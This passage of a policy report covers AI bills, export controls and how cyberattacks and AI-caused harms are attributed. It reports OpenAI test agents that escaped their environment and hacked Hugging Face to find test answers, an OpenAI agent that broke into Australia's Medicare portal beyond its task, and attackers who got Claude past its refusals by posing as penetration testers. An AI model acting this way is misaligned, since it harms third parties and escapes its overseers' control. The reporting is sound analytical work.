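Congress could turn some of these promises into duties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how early the government could step in:

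- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

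In the cryptography case, the weaknesses came to light while the companies were testing unreleased models, so a rule that applies at release would have come too late to govern the discovery. It could still have kept the public from getting a model able to repeat the discovery. Evaluators inside the companies might have learned of the result as it happened, without waiting for a report. That is probably the strongest argument for the SAFE AI draft, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

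All three bills also depend on where the developer is. A US regulator can block a release by an American company and perhaps keep a foreign company's product off the US market, but it cannot stop a laboratory in Beijing from putting a file online.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Export controls let a government limit what people abroad can obtain by stopping goods and knowledge from leaving the country. They are much harder to ignore than an accord, since a company that knowingly breaks them commits a crime. Governments' first attempt to apply them to hacking tools went badly.

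The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states, including the United States and Russia but not China, that agrees by consensus which weapons and dual-use goods its members should control. Each member then writes the list into its own law. In December 2013, after reports that repressive governments had used European spyware against dissidents, the members added items related to "intrusion software" to the list. They defined this as software that evades monitoring or defeats a device's protections, and either takes or alters data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside.

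The drafters controlled the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop would then be exporting it. The control on technology caused most of the trouble, because in export law "technology" includes information. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a small program to prove that an attacker could use it. Explaining that program to a software maker abroad could count as exporting technology, and so could discussing it with a foreign colleague in the same office.

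When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, security researchers and companies objected almost unanimously. Google warned that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences, and that the rule could cover emails, bug-tracking systems and some in-person conversations. HP withdrew from sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan that year because of legal uncertainty. The objectors mainly argued that the code a defender writes to demonstrate a flaw may be the same code an attacker uses to exploit it, so a definition based on what the code does will cover both. Waiting weeks for a licence hurts defenders more, because attackers won't apply for one.

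The department gave up its draft, and the US government asked the other members to change the text. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the control on software to tools for creating, delivering or commanding intrusion software, and left out ordinary updating tools. The US version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The drafters could not find a way to tell good code from bad, so they exempted the activities that defenders need.

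### Export controls on models

Export controls that depend on a tool's purpose are harder to apply to a frontier model than to hacking software, because the model has many more uses. Governments can avoid judging purpose by controlling the model's weights, which are an identifiable file. In January 2025, the US government issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The rule exempted published weights. The Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

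China proposed broader controls on AI exports on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim and said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

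Both governments exempted what was already public, which is sensible because nobody can recall it. China's draft also does not restrict hosted access, so a foreigner could use a restricted model over the internet, but the developer would keep the weights and could close the account. How China treats future open releases may matter more. If Beijing began refusing licences for them, it could hold back a supply of strong open-weight models that American law cannot reach. The promise of simplified licensing suggests it does not plan to, at least for now.

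The 2017 Wassenaar exemptions would be worth copying in any control on AI research. A rule that treated the mathematics behind the cryptography findings as restricted technology could stop the companies from explaining the findings to foreign engineers who have to replace the affected algorithms. Secrecy may be justified for a while, but the rule should give defenders a way to get the details.

### A few large companies and many copies

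Frontier AI is in some respects easier for governments to reach than hacking tools. A skilled person can write an exploit on a laptop and sell it through an obscure broker. Training a frontier model takes a rich company, huge numbers of specialised chips, and buildings so large that outsiders can follow their construction from satellite images and planning permits. Few companies can do this, so the White House needed only six signatures for its accord. A government can inspect such a site and, if necessary, cut off its supply of chips or power.

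All of this applies to training and hosting, but it doesn't help once somebody publishes the weights of a model of similar ability, which now happens quickly. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated in October that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

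These figures probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are for the most dangerous work. Raschka compares them with closed models that the public can use, while the cryptography findings came from models the companies had not released. A good benchmark average also doesn't mean a model can repeat a particular mathematical discovery. And if an attack still needs as much computing power as VandeHei's account suggests, having the weights would not be enough to carry it out.

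Even so, open-weight models lag the best closed ones by less time than defenders need. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin report that federal agencies have until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 to protect digital signatures in those systems, and until 2035 for everything else. Soghoian notes that NIST, the US standards agency, has promised a faster schedule for retiring the old algorithms. If the lag stayed near its present length, open-weight models would overtake today's best closed ones several years before the 2035 deadline.

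Even complete control over the closed developers would give a government a head start of perhaps a few months to a year, and the benefit depends on how many defenders use it. Cloudflare has brought its target forward from 2029 to the end of 2027, citing AI-accelerated research. Most organisations have far fewer engineers to spare for the work and have not been briefed on where to begin.

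## How a cyberattack is attributed to a state

Governments can punish a violation of a cyber norm only if they know who committed it. Attribution means establishing who or what caused a harmful act. For a cyberattack, it involves three separate tasks. Investigators link the intrusion to a group of people, politicians decide whether to publicly accuse a government, and lawyers assess whether the intrusion counts as an act of the state under international law.

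### From an intrusion to a suspect

Many specialists once thought that identifying who was behind a cyberattack was nearly impossible, because attackers can hide behind hijacked computers in several countries. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) replied that investigators had long been doing it successfully. The paper describes attribution as a process of gradually reducing uncertainty. Technical analysts establish how the intruders got in and what their code did. Other analysts add further intelligence to work out what kind of operation it was, and senior officials test the conclusions and ask who was responsible and why. Confidence tends to fall through these stages, because a log file can show how someone entered a network but seldom why.

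Hackers leave clues largely because they reuse servers, domain names and code to save effort. Researchers were reasonably certain that whoever wrote Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, also wrote a program called Duqu, because the two shared code that was not widely available. Government hackers also leave clues by working office hours. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese officers whose control systems were active during business hours in Shanghai and off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends.

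Investigators sometimes identify a person before they identify a state. In June 2014 the security company CrowdStrike was tracking a hacker who used the handle "cpyy". Registration data connected the handle to a Chen Ping, whose online photo album had a folder named "office". The pictures showed military hats and a building, which a CrowdStrike researcher located in Shanghai and identified as the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan found this convincing, although two other security companies, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of research into hackers' online identities.

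Attackers can fake many of these clues. Working hours and language settings are easy to change, and Russian military hackers have imitated the malware of a North Korean group. Intelligence agencies can check such evidence against sources that a private company lacks. When intruders stole data from the Pentagon, NASA and other US bodies in the late 1990s, the FBI was at first overwhelmed. A military task force then added evidence from intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial photographs, which it searched for buildings with newly installed communications equipment. The investigators traced the theft to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

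Spending also improved attribution. In October 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, announced that two years of "significant investments in forensics" were producing results. Panetta had a reason to sound confident because he wanted to deter attackers, but the published record supports his claim. Competition between security companies had also made their reports more detailed. Rid and Buchanan still expected some cases to get harder, because attackers learn from published mistakes and use stronger encryption. Good investigations also take time, and a government in a crisis may have to decide before its analysts have finished.

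### Deciding to accuse

A government that has identified an attacker may prefer to say nothing. An accusation can reveal how its agencies got the evidence, upset a negotiation, or create pressure for a response that it doesn't want to make. *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2023) therefore treats the decision whether to accuse publicly as a set of trade-offs. A government needs to understand the operation, the group behind it, the wider political situation, what its allies will do, and what the law allows.

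Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing evidence makes an accusation more credible, lets outside experts add to the analysis, and shows other organisations what to look for on their own networks. Governments have often published less than companies. In the 2012 speech, Panetta described an attack on the Saudi state oil company and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, without giving evidence of a connection. The 2014 indictment of the Chinese officers was far more specific but still contained less forensic detail than the security company Mandiant had published about the same unit 15 months earlier.

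Countries differ a good deal in how often they make official accusations. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, counted 164 accusations by four countries: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan. The study found no clear shared understanding of how a state should make such accusations responsibly.

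The UN norms offer only general guidance. Under norm (b), states should consider all relevant information, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the damage. The UN experts added that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government, and that states should substantiate their accusations. But they did not settle how much evidence is enough or who should see it. In May 2018 Britain's attorney general argued that no law requires a state to publish the evidence behind an accusation.

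The legal scholar Eichensehr (2020) proposes a legal requirement to publish enough evidence for others to check or corroborate an attribution. Several companies and think tanks have proposed an international body to make attributions. Eichensehr would welcome such a body alongside the governments, companies and researchers that make them now, but not in place of them. This seems right, because a single body would be easier to obstruct, and several investigators can correct one another's mistakes.

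### When the act is legally the state's own

In 2001, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted a set of articles on when a state has broken international law. Article 2 requires that the conduct be attributable to the state and that it breach one of the state's obligations (Centre for International Law, *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001). Four of the articles matter most for cyberattacks. The examples below are hypothetical.

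| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any organ of the state, at any level | An officer in a military hacking unit |
| 5 | A body with legal authority to exercise government powers, when it uses them | A company that the law empowers to run wiretaps |
| 8 | People who act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A criminal gang that an intelligence service orders to attack a power company |
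| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | Volunteers whose attack a government later takes over and continues |

Attacks by soldiers are the easiest to attribute, because a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their orders. Most disputes are about Article 8. If an intelligence service gives a gang money and software and the gang attacks a hospital, the state's responsibility depends on how closely it controlled the gang. International courts have set two different standards for how much control is required.

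The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set the stricter test in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contra rebels. The United States had financed and supported the rebels, but the court ruled that it would be responsible for their abuses only where it had "effective control" of the particular operations. In 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control" of an armed group, which meant helping to plan and supervise its military operations as well as paying for them. The hospital's government would have to show that the intelligence service controlled that attack to meet the ICJ's test, while a general role in running the gang's operations might be enough for the tribunal's.

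In 2007, the ICJ kept to the effective control test in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Cassese (2007), who had been a judge in the Tadić appeal, criticised the decision in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, arguing that precedent and state practice supported the looser Tadić test for organised groups. Effective control remains the safer basis for a claim against a state, but it is harder to prove, which benefits governments that work through criminals.

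The standard of proof is also high. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), charges of exceptional gravity against a state must be proved by evidence that is "fully conclusive", as must the attribution of the acts to that state. That case concerned genocide, and most cyberattacks are much less serious, so a court might accept weaker evidence. But an intelligence agency that is confident in a source may still be unwilling to reveal it to judges.

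Due diligence, the duty in norm (c), is another way to hold a state to account. The victim need not prove that the government ordered the attack, only that it knew of the attack and failed to take reasonable steps. Governments disagree on whether this duty is binding law in cyberspace, which weakens it. The Netherlands holds that it is binding, while Britain sees too little state practice to establish such a rule. The UN experts also said that notifying a state of an attack from its territory does not imply that the state is responsible for it.

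### NotPetya, from attack to indictment

On 27 June 2017, malicious software later called NotPetya disabled computers across Ukraine and then in many other countries. It cost just three of its victims a combined total of nearly $1 billion. Like ordinary ransomware, it encrypted files and demanded $300 in bitcoin, but the attackers had no way of restoring the files even if a victim paid, which suggests that extortion may not have been their aim. Within days, the Slovak security company ESET linked the attack to a group already known for hacking Ukrainian targets.

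Ukraine's security service blamed its Russian counterparts on 1 July 2017, but Britain, the United States and Australia took almost eight months to accuse Russia. In February 2018 the British Foreign Office announced that the Russian military was responsible, based on the National Cyber Security Centre's assessment that the military was "almost certainly" behind the attack. The government concluded from that assessment and "the broader context" that the Kremlin was responsible too. This second step was hardly necessary in law, because a military unit's conduct counts as the state's own. The Foreign Office accused Russia of disregarding Ukrainian sovereignty but did not name any legal rule that Russia had broken.

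The announcement gave no technical evidence. The German broadcaster DW reported that the White House called the attack part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine, which suggests a motive but does not prove who was responsible. The Australian Government (2018) also blamed Russia the next day, on the advice of its own intelligence agencies and after consulting the United States and Britain. Close allies share intelligence, so the three accusations may not rest on three independent investigations. Russia called the claims groundless and pointed out that the attack had also hit Russian companies.

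Much more detail came in October 2020, when a grand jury in Pittsburgh charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The indictment, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), sets out the operation roughly as follows:

1. The officers got into the code of M.E.Doc, a popular Ukrainian program for filing taxes, and hid their own code in updates issued in April, May and June 2017.
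2. The altered updates collected the official identification numbers of the organisations that installed them, so the officers could look up who was infected.
3. On 27 June, for a little over three hours, the officers redirected update requests to a server they controlled in France, which sent out NotPetya.
4. The program stole passwords and used known software flaws to spread through each network and into others connected to it. The officers celebrated afterwards.

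The UN experts were right to be cautious about territory, since nobody would blame France for the attack because of the French server. The indictment also names the officers who allegedly wrote parts of the program, and describes their research into Ukrainian identification numbers in the weeks before the attack. Investigators could not easily have learned this from the victims' computers alone, so they probably had access to accounts or servers that the officers used. But the passages on NotPetya are allegations without the underlying logs or messages, and no court has tested them at a trial of the officers. The charges also concern the guilt of individuals under US law, not Russia's responsibility under international law.

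The direct consequences for Russia were modest. The US Treasury cited NotPetya when it sanctioned the GRU and several of its officers in March 2018, but the GRU had already been under US sanctions since 2016. The European Union added the six officers' unit to its own sanctions list in July 2020. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, and in April 2022 the US government was still offering up to $10 million for information on the six. They can't safely travel to countries that might arrest them, which is probably the most tangible penalty they face.

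### Whether accusation changes behaviour

The effect of an accusation is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the attacker would have done without it. But there is reasonable evidence that exposure disrupts particular operations. Rid and Buchanan report that after Mandiant exposed the Chinese unit in February 2013, the activity described in its report stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until almost 160 days after publication. Another group dismantled its Spanish-language spying operation within an hour of Kaspersky's report on it.

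Blame may have had little to do with the disappearance. Two other operations that Kaspersky exposed in 2013 also disappeared, although its reports had not named even a suspected country. Their operators had a practical reason to stop, because defenders now knew which servers and files to look for. Another group moved its servers to Hong Kong and kept operating.

Chinese theft of trade secrets is the best example of a state changing its policy after being accused. In September 2015, after the indictment of the five officers and a threat of sanctions, China agreed with the United States that neither government would steal business secrets to benefit its companies. FireEye later reported a large fall in intrusions by Chinese groups. But the fall had begun about a year before the agreement, and China was reorganising its military and cracking down on corruption at the time, so the accusation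 was at most one cause among several. The United States had also backed the accusation with a credible threat to trade that mattered to China.

The Russian record is less encouraging, because public accusations did not persuade the GRU to give up destructive hacking. The 2020 indictment charges the same GRU unit with trying to hack the investigators of a nerve agent poisoning, in an operation in April 2018, two months after Britain and its allies blamed Russia for NotPetya. It also charges the unit with defacing about 15,000 Georgian websites in October 2019. Neither operation spread out of control as NotPetya had, so the unit may have become more careful, though two operations are weak evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Russian GRU Officers and One Civilian Charged for Conspiring to Hack Ukrainian Government* describes charges against members of another GRU unit over attacks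 before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

This is consistent with Edwards and Axelrod (2017), who model blame as a game between an attacker and a victim. The victim's best choice depends on how well it can identify the attacker, whether it has a workable punishment, and how vulnerable the attacker is. In some conditions, the victim does better to tolerate an attack. Even then, an accusation that fails to deter may help defenders or prepare the ground for sanctions. Rid and Buchanan worried that, in the longer run, hackers who never suffer consequences would stop fearing discovery.

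### What attribution depends on

Investigators in all these cases were looking for someone with a purpose. A ransom note that could never earn a ransom was useful evidence because someone must have written it to mislead the victims. Targets and working hours help for the same reason. The 2001 articles do not generally require intent, so a state can be responsible for an accident caused by its own organs. But public blame is meant to change the mind of someone who chose to attack, and an AI agent may cause harm that nobody chose.

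The accused must also have something to lose from being blamed. China had trade to lose, whereas Russia had already accepted a good deal of isolation and could deny everything with little further harm to itself. If the culprits are criminals with no government behind them, the case is a police matter, and other states can press the country they operate from only for failing to stop them.

Finally, someone other than the accused state must be able to investigate. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020), prosecutors thank authorities in Ukraine, Georgia, South Korea, New Zealand and Britain, along with many victims and companies such as Google and Cisco. The infected computers and much of the rented infrastructure were outside Russia's control, so investigators were able to build a case without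 its help.

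## How harm caused by an AI system is attributed

The NotPetya investigators started from the victims' computers and worked backwards. When a hosted model causes harm, its developer may also have a record of what the model did, command by command. Whether such a record exists, and who gets to see it, depends on how the AI came to be involved. The cases so far fall into four kinds:

| Kind of case | Who holds the evidence | What investigators can usually show | Who answers in law |
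|---|---|---|---|
| Someone misuses a hosted model | The developer (requests and accounts) and the victim (network logs) | What the model did and for which accounts, but less often who owned the accounts | The user, and a state if the user worked for it |
| A developer's own agent does damage nobody asked for | The developer, and the victim if it noticed | Most of what happened, if the developer looks and tells | The developer, though many laws require knowledge or fault |
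| Someone misuses an open-weight model | The victim, and whoever owns the machines that ran the model | How the intruder got in, but often not which model did the work | The user, if anyone finds them |
| People and software share a decision | The organisation that acted | Who acted, but often not how much the software contributed | The organisation or its state, and individuals only if they were at fault |

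Real cases can be mixtures, for instance when a criminal's agent does something the criminal never asked for.

### A spying campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes its investigation over the next ten days. The attackers had picked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. They entered each target into a system built around Claude that looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the attackers posed as employees of a security firm testing its clients' defences. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

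Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. A victim might see from its network logs that an intruder was unusually fast, but could not tell how people and software had divided the work. Anthropic could also see that Claude sometimes misled the attackers by inventing passwords or presenting public information as a secret discovery.

Anthropic said with "high confidence" in its shorter summary that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. Neither document sets out the evidence. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of it in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and their targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The attackers mostly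 worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein added that he could not share everything.

These are the same sorts of clues that investigators used before AI, with the same weaknesses. Activity during office hours may also become a less useful clue, because it reflected when people were at work to start Claude's tasks and approve its next steps, and an agent that needs no approval can work through the weekend.

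Critics objected mainly to what Anthropic's report left out. Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other organisations can look for in their own logs. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without these indicators, nobody else could tell whether the same campaign had hit them. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found nothing in the report that a defender could act on, and The Stack quoted a consultant who complained that it lacked even an "attribution hint". Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with partners, but this does not let the public check an accusation against China.

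Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own. Saade speculated that they wanted to be seen. The odd choice of model could also be a reason to doubt that the Chinese state was involved.

Anthropic's claim that somebody used Claude to break into computers deserves more trust than its claim that the attackers were sponsored by the Chinese state. It had direct evidence of the misuse, and the admission was embarrassing, although it also advertised how capable Claude was. Outsiders have to trust the company about China, and its report would not meet the standard of published evidence that Eichensehr proposes for governments. "State-sponsored" is also an analyst's term, so a lawyer would still have to ask whether the attackers acted on the Chinese government's instructions or under its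 direction or control. Anthropic could see only what happened through Claude, and that activity would probably contain no trace of such orders.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes how an intruder got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack, but not whose agent it was or whether the model behind it was hosted or open-weight. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

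Hugging Face used AI in the investigation. Its staff first sent the logs to hosted frontier models, but safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack code. They then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines and did in hours what would usually have taken days. Filters that block investigators as well as attackers therefore make attribution harder.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards turned off, and the models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

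OpenAI's later technical report explains how the two companies made the connection. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion, and its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

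The companies solved the case by comparing passwords and a server name, much as investigators of human hackers do. Neither company's records were enough on their own. Nobody identified the models from the way they wrote or behaved.

OpenAI's July announcement said its security team had discovered the activity. In August, state attorneys general wrote to the company alleging that it had been unaware of the escape until after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it. The technical report supports part of each account. OpenAI's own tool raised the alert, but six days after the compromise of Hugging Face had ended and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly.

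Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that, after OpenAI had named its models, Hugging Face still had to correct its account of third parties on 30 July. The maintainers of the hacking test had played no part in OpenAI's use of it, and an unknown outsider had set up an application that the agents used. Most hacking investigations turn up servers that belong to innocent people, such as the French server in NotPetya, and AI agents that use whatever they find online will probably involve more of them.

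The motive would also have been hard to guess from outside. Hugging Face saw stolen credentials and access to internal data, which would normally suggest a spy or a criminal. It wrote that the attack matched what the industry had forecast. OpenAI knew what task it had given the models and could review the reasoning they wrote while working. Such reasoning does not always accurately explain why a model acted, but investigators of human hackers seldom have anything like it.

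### Who answers for an agent

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, telling it to preserve its records but not yet to hand them over. The letter listed eleven categories of records, including internal reviews, earlier intrusions by OpenAI's models, and notes that one agent had reportedly left for future versions of itself. They warned that failing to preserve the records could lead to court sanctions, and asked OpenAI to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show it could run one safely. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena.

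The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. Its central allegation is that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access but is not seeking damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

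LASST relies partly on AB 316, a 2025 California law that stops a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST still has to prove the rest of its case, including its allegation about what people at OpenAI knew. Nobody has shown that anyone there told the models to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI calls the models' actions unintended, but it concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

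The case may also end before a court decides who is responsible for an agent's actions. Hugging Face is not a party to it, and LASST claims the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. A judge could find that injury too remote and dismiss the suit.

California's own suit, filed on 16 November, instead accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by developing products without suitable safeguards, and of misleading the public about it (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). This looks like the stronger theory because it concerns decisions people made before the agents did anything, so a court would not have to consider what software can know. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem that other major AI companies share.

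### The Medicare breach and the law between states

Hugging Face at least noticed its intruder. Australia learned about a similar breach from the company responsible for it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament:

- **19 June:** An internal OpenAI agent with the task of researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.
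- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** Agency staff came across the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** They confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

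In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. The email took nine days to get from Services Australia's inbox to the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials. That was slow, but 83 days had passed before OpenAI sent it, at least 29 of them after its security team had recorded the incident. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the UN and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been affected.

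To hold the United States responsible, Australia would first have to show that the breach was an act of the American state, and the 2001 articles on state responsibility offer few grounds for that. OpenAI is a private company, and testing an AI agent on a research task is not an exercise of government powers. There is no sign that the US government knew of the agent's task, so the claim would fail under both the strict and the loose test of control. The government also has not adopted the breach as its own.

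The answer would be different if a US government agency had been running the same agent. The conduct would then be the state's own, and the United States could not defend itself by saying that nobody had planned the break-in. That would settle attribution, but Australia would still have to name an obligation that the United States had broken, and states disagree about whether reading files on another government's server breaks one. International law therefore covers an accident in a government laboratory more readily than the same accident at a company, although companies have the best models.

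Due diligence looks more promising, but it depends on what the government knew. In June the US government probably knew nothing about the breach, and OpenAI apparently didn't either. OpenAI knew by mid-August, but a company's knowledge is not automatically its government's, and by then there was no intrusion left to stop. Australia could not have notified the United States, because it had not heard of the breach.

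Australia would have a better case if it happened again, because ignorance would be a much weaker excuse. Since July, the US government has had public notice that agents under test at OpenAI can get into other people's computers, and Australia could argue that reasonable steps now include making developers prevent this. The United States could reply that a general warning is not notice of a particular attack, and that the UN experts do not expect states to monitor everything.

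For the June breach, that leaves Australian law and OpenAI itself. Criminal hacking laws usually require that someone meant to gain access, and in this case perhaps no one did. According to Information Age, the breach has strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

### Open-weight models and the limits of traces

If the agents at Hugging Face had run on an open-weight model, on servers that a criminal had rented under a false name, Hugging Face would still have had the same log of 17,000 events. But the model's developer would have had no matching credentials or other evidence to contribute, even if it wanted to help.

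Investigators could still use the methods that worked before AI, such as tracing the servers, the stolen passwords and the payments. The criminal's computer might also hold the model's instructions and a full log of its work, which would be better evidence than most hackers leave, but the police would have to find and seize the computer to get it.

As a shortcut, researchers have tried to recognise a model from its output. Language models have habits of wording that can be distinctive. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five well-known chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and much of the signal remained after another model had rewritten or translated the text. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini and colleagues used as few as eight carefully chosen questions to identify,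 with more than 95% accuracy, which of 42 model versions was answering.

Other work tries to detect whether an intruder is an AI agent. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up deliberately vulnerable servers and planted instructions on them that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack program would ignore. They also timed the responses, because a language model usually answers such a prompt faster than a person can.

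These are useful results, but they fall well short of what an investigator needs:

- The classifiers choose from a list of known models. A criminal may have retrained an open-weight model, which changes its habits, or may use one that is not on the list.
- Intruders leave commands more often than essays. Two models that run the same scanning tool will leave nearly the same trace.
- An attacker does not have to answer questions, although an agent that reads planted text may do so by accident.
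- Attackers can imitate a rival's model, as Russian hackers have imitated North Korean malware.

A developer can add a watermark, a hidden pattern, to the text a hosted model produces, but someone who has the weights can usually switch it off or remove it with further training. Short commands also leave little room for a watermark.

Even a perfect identification would show only which model was used, not who used it. If the model is hosted, investigators then know which company to ask for records, but many thousands of people may have downloaded an open-weight model, so identifying it may do little to narrow the search.

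The law does not help much either. The user is responsible, but a victim who cannot find the user may want to sue the company that released the model. The victim would have to show which model caused the harm, and that releasing it made a difference when similar models were already available. Even Hugging Face, with its expertise in open models, could not tell from its logs whether the agent was using one.

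### The school in Minab

In war, AI more often advises people than acts alone. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help select targets, contributed to strikes on more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame that strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

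The companies involved accept no blame. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir saw no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

These accounts could all be true. An old record might list a building as military, the software might pass it on, and an officer with many targets to review might approve it. To find out what went wrong, an investigator would need to know what the system displayed, what data that was based on, what warnings people had raised, and how long the officer had to review the target. The Pentagon is in the best position to know, and it had not released its findings by 26 November.

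Identifying the responsible state is much easier. If US forces carried out the strike, as the officials' accounts imply, the strike is attributable to the United States, whatever the software recommended. Whether it was unlawful depends largely on the precautions those forces took. Individuals are harder to hold to account, because war crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness, and an officer who trusted a bad recommendation may have had neither.

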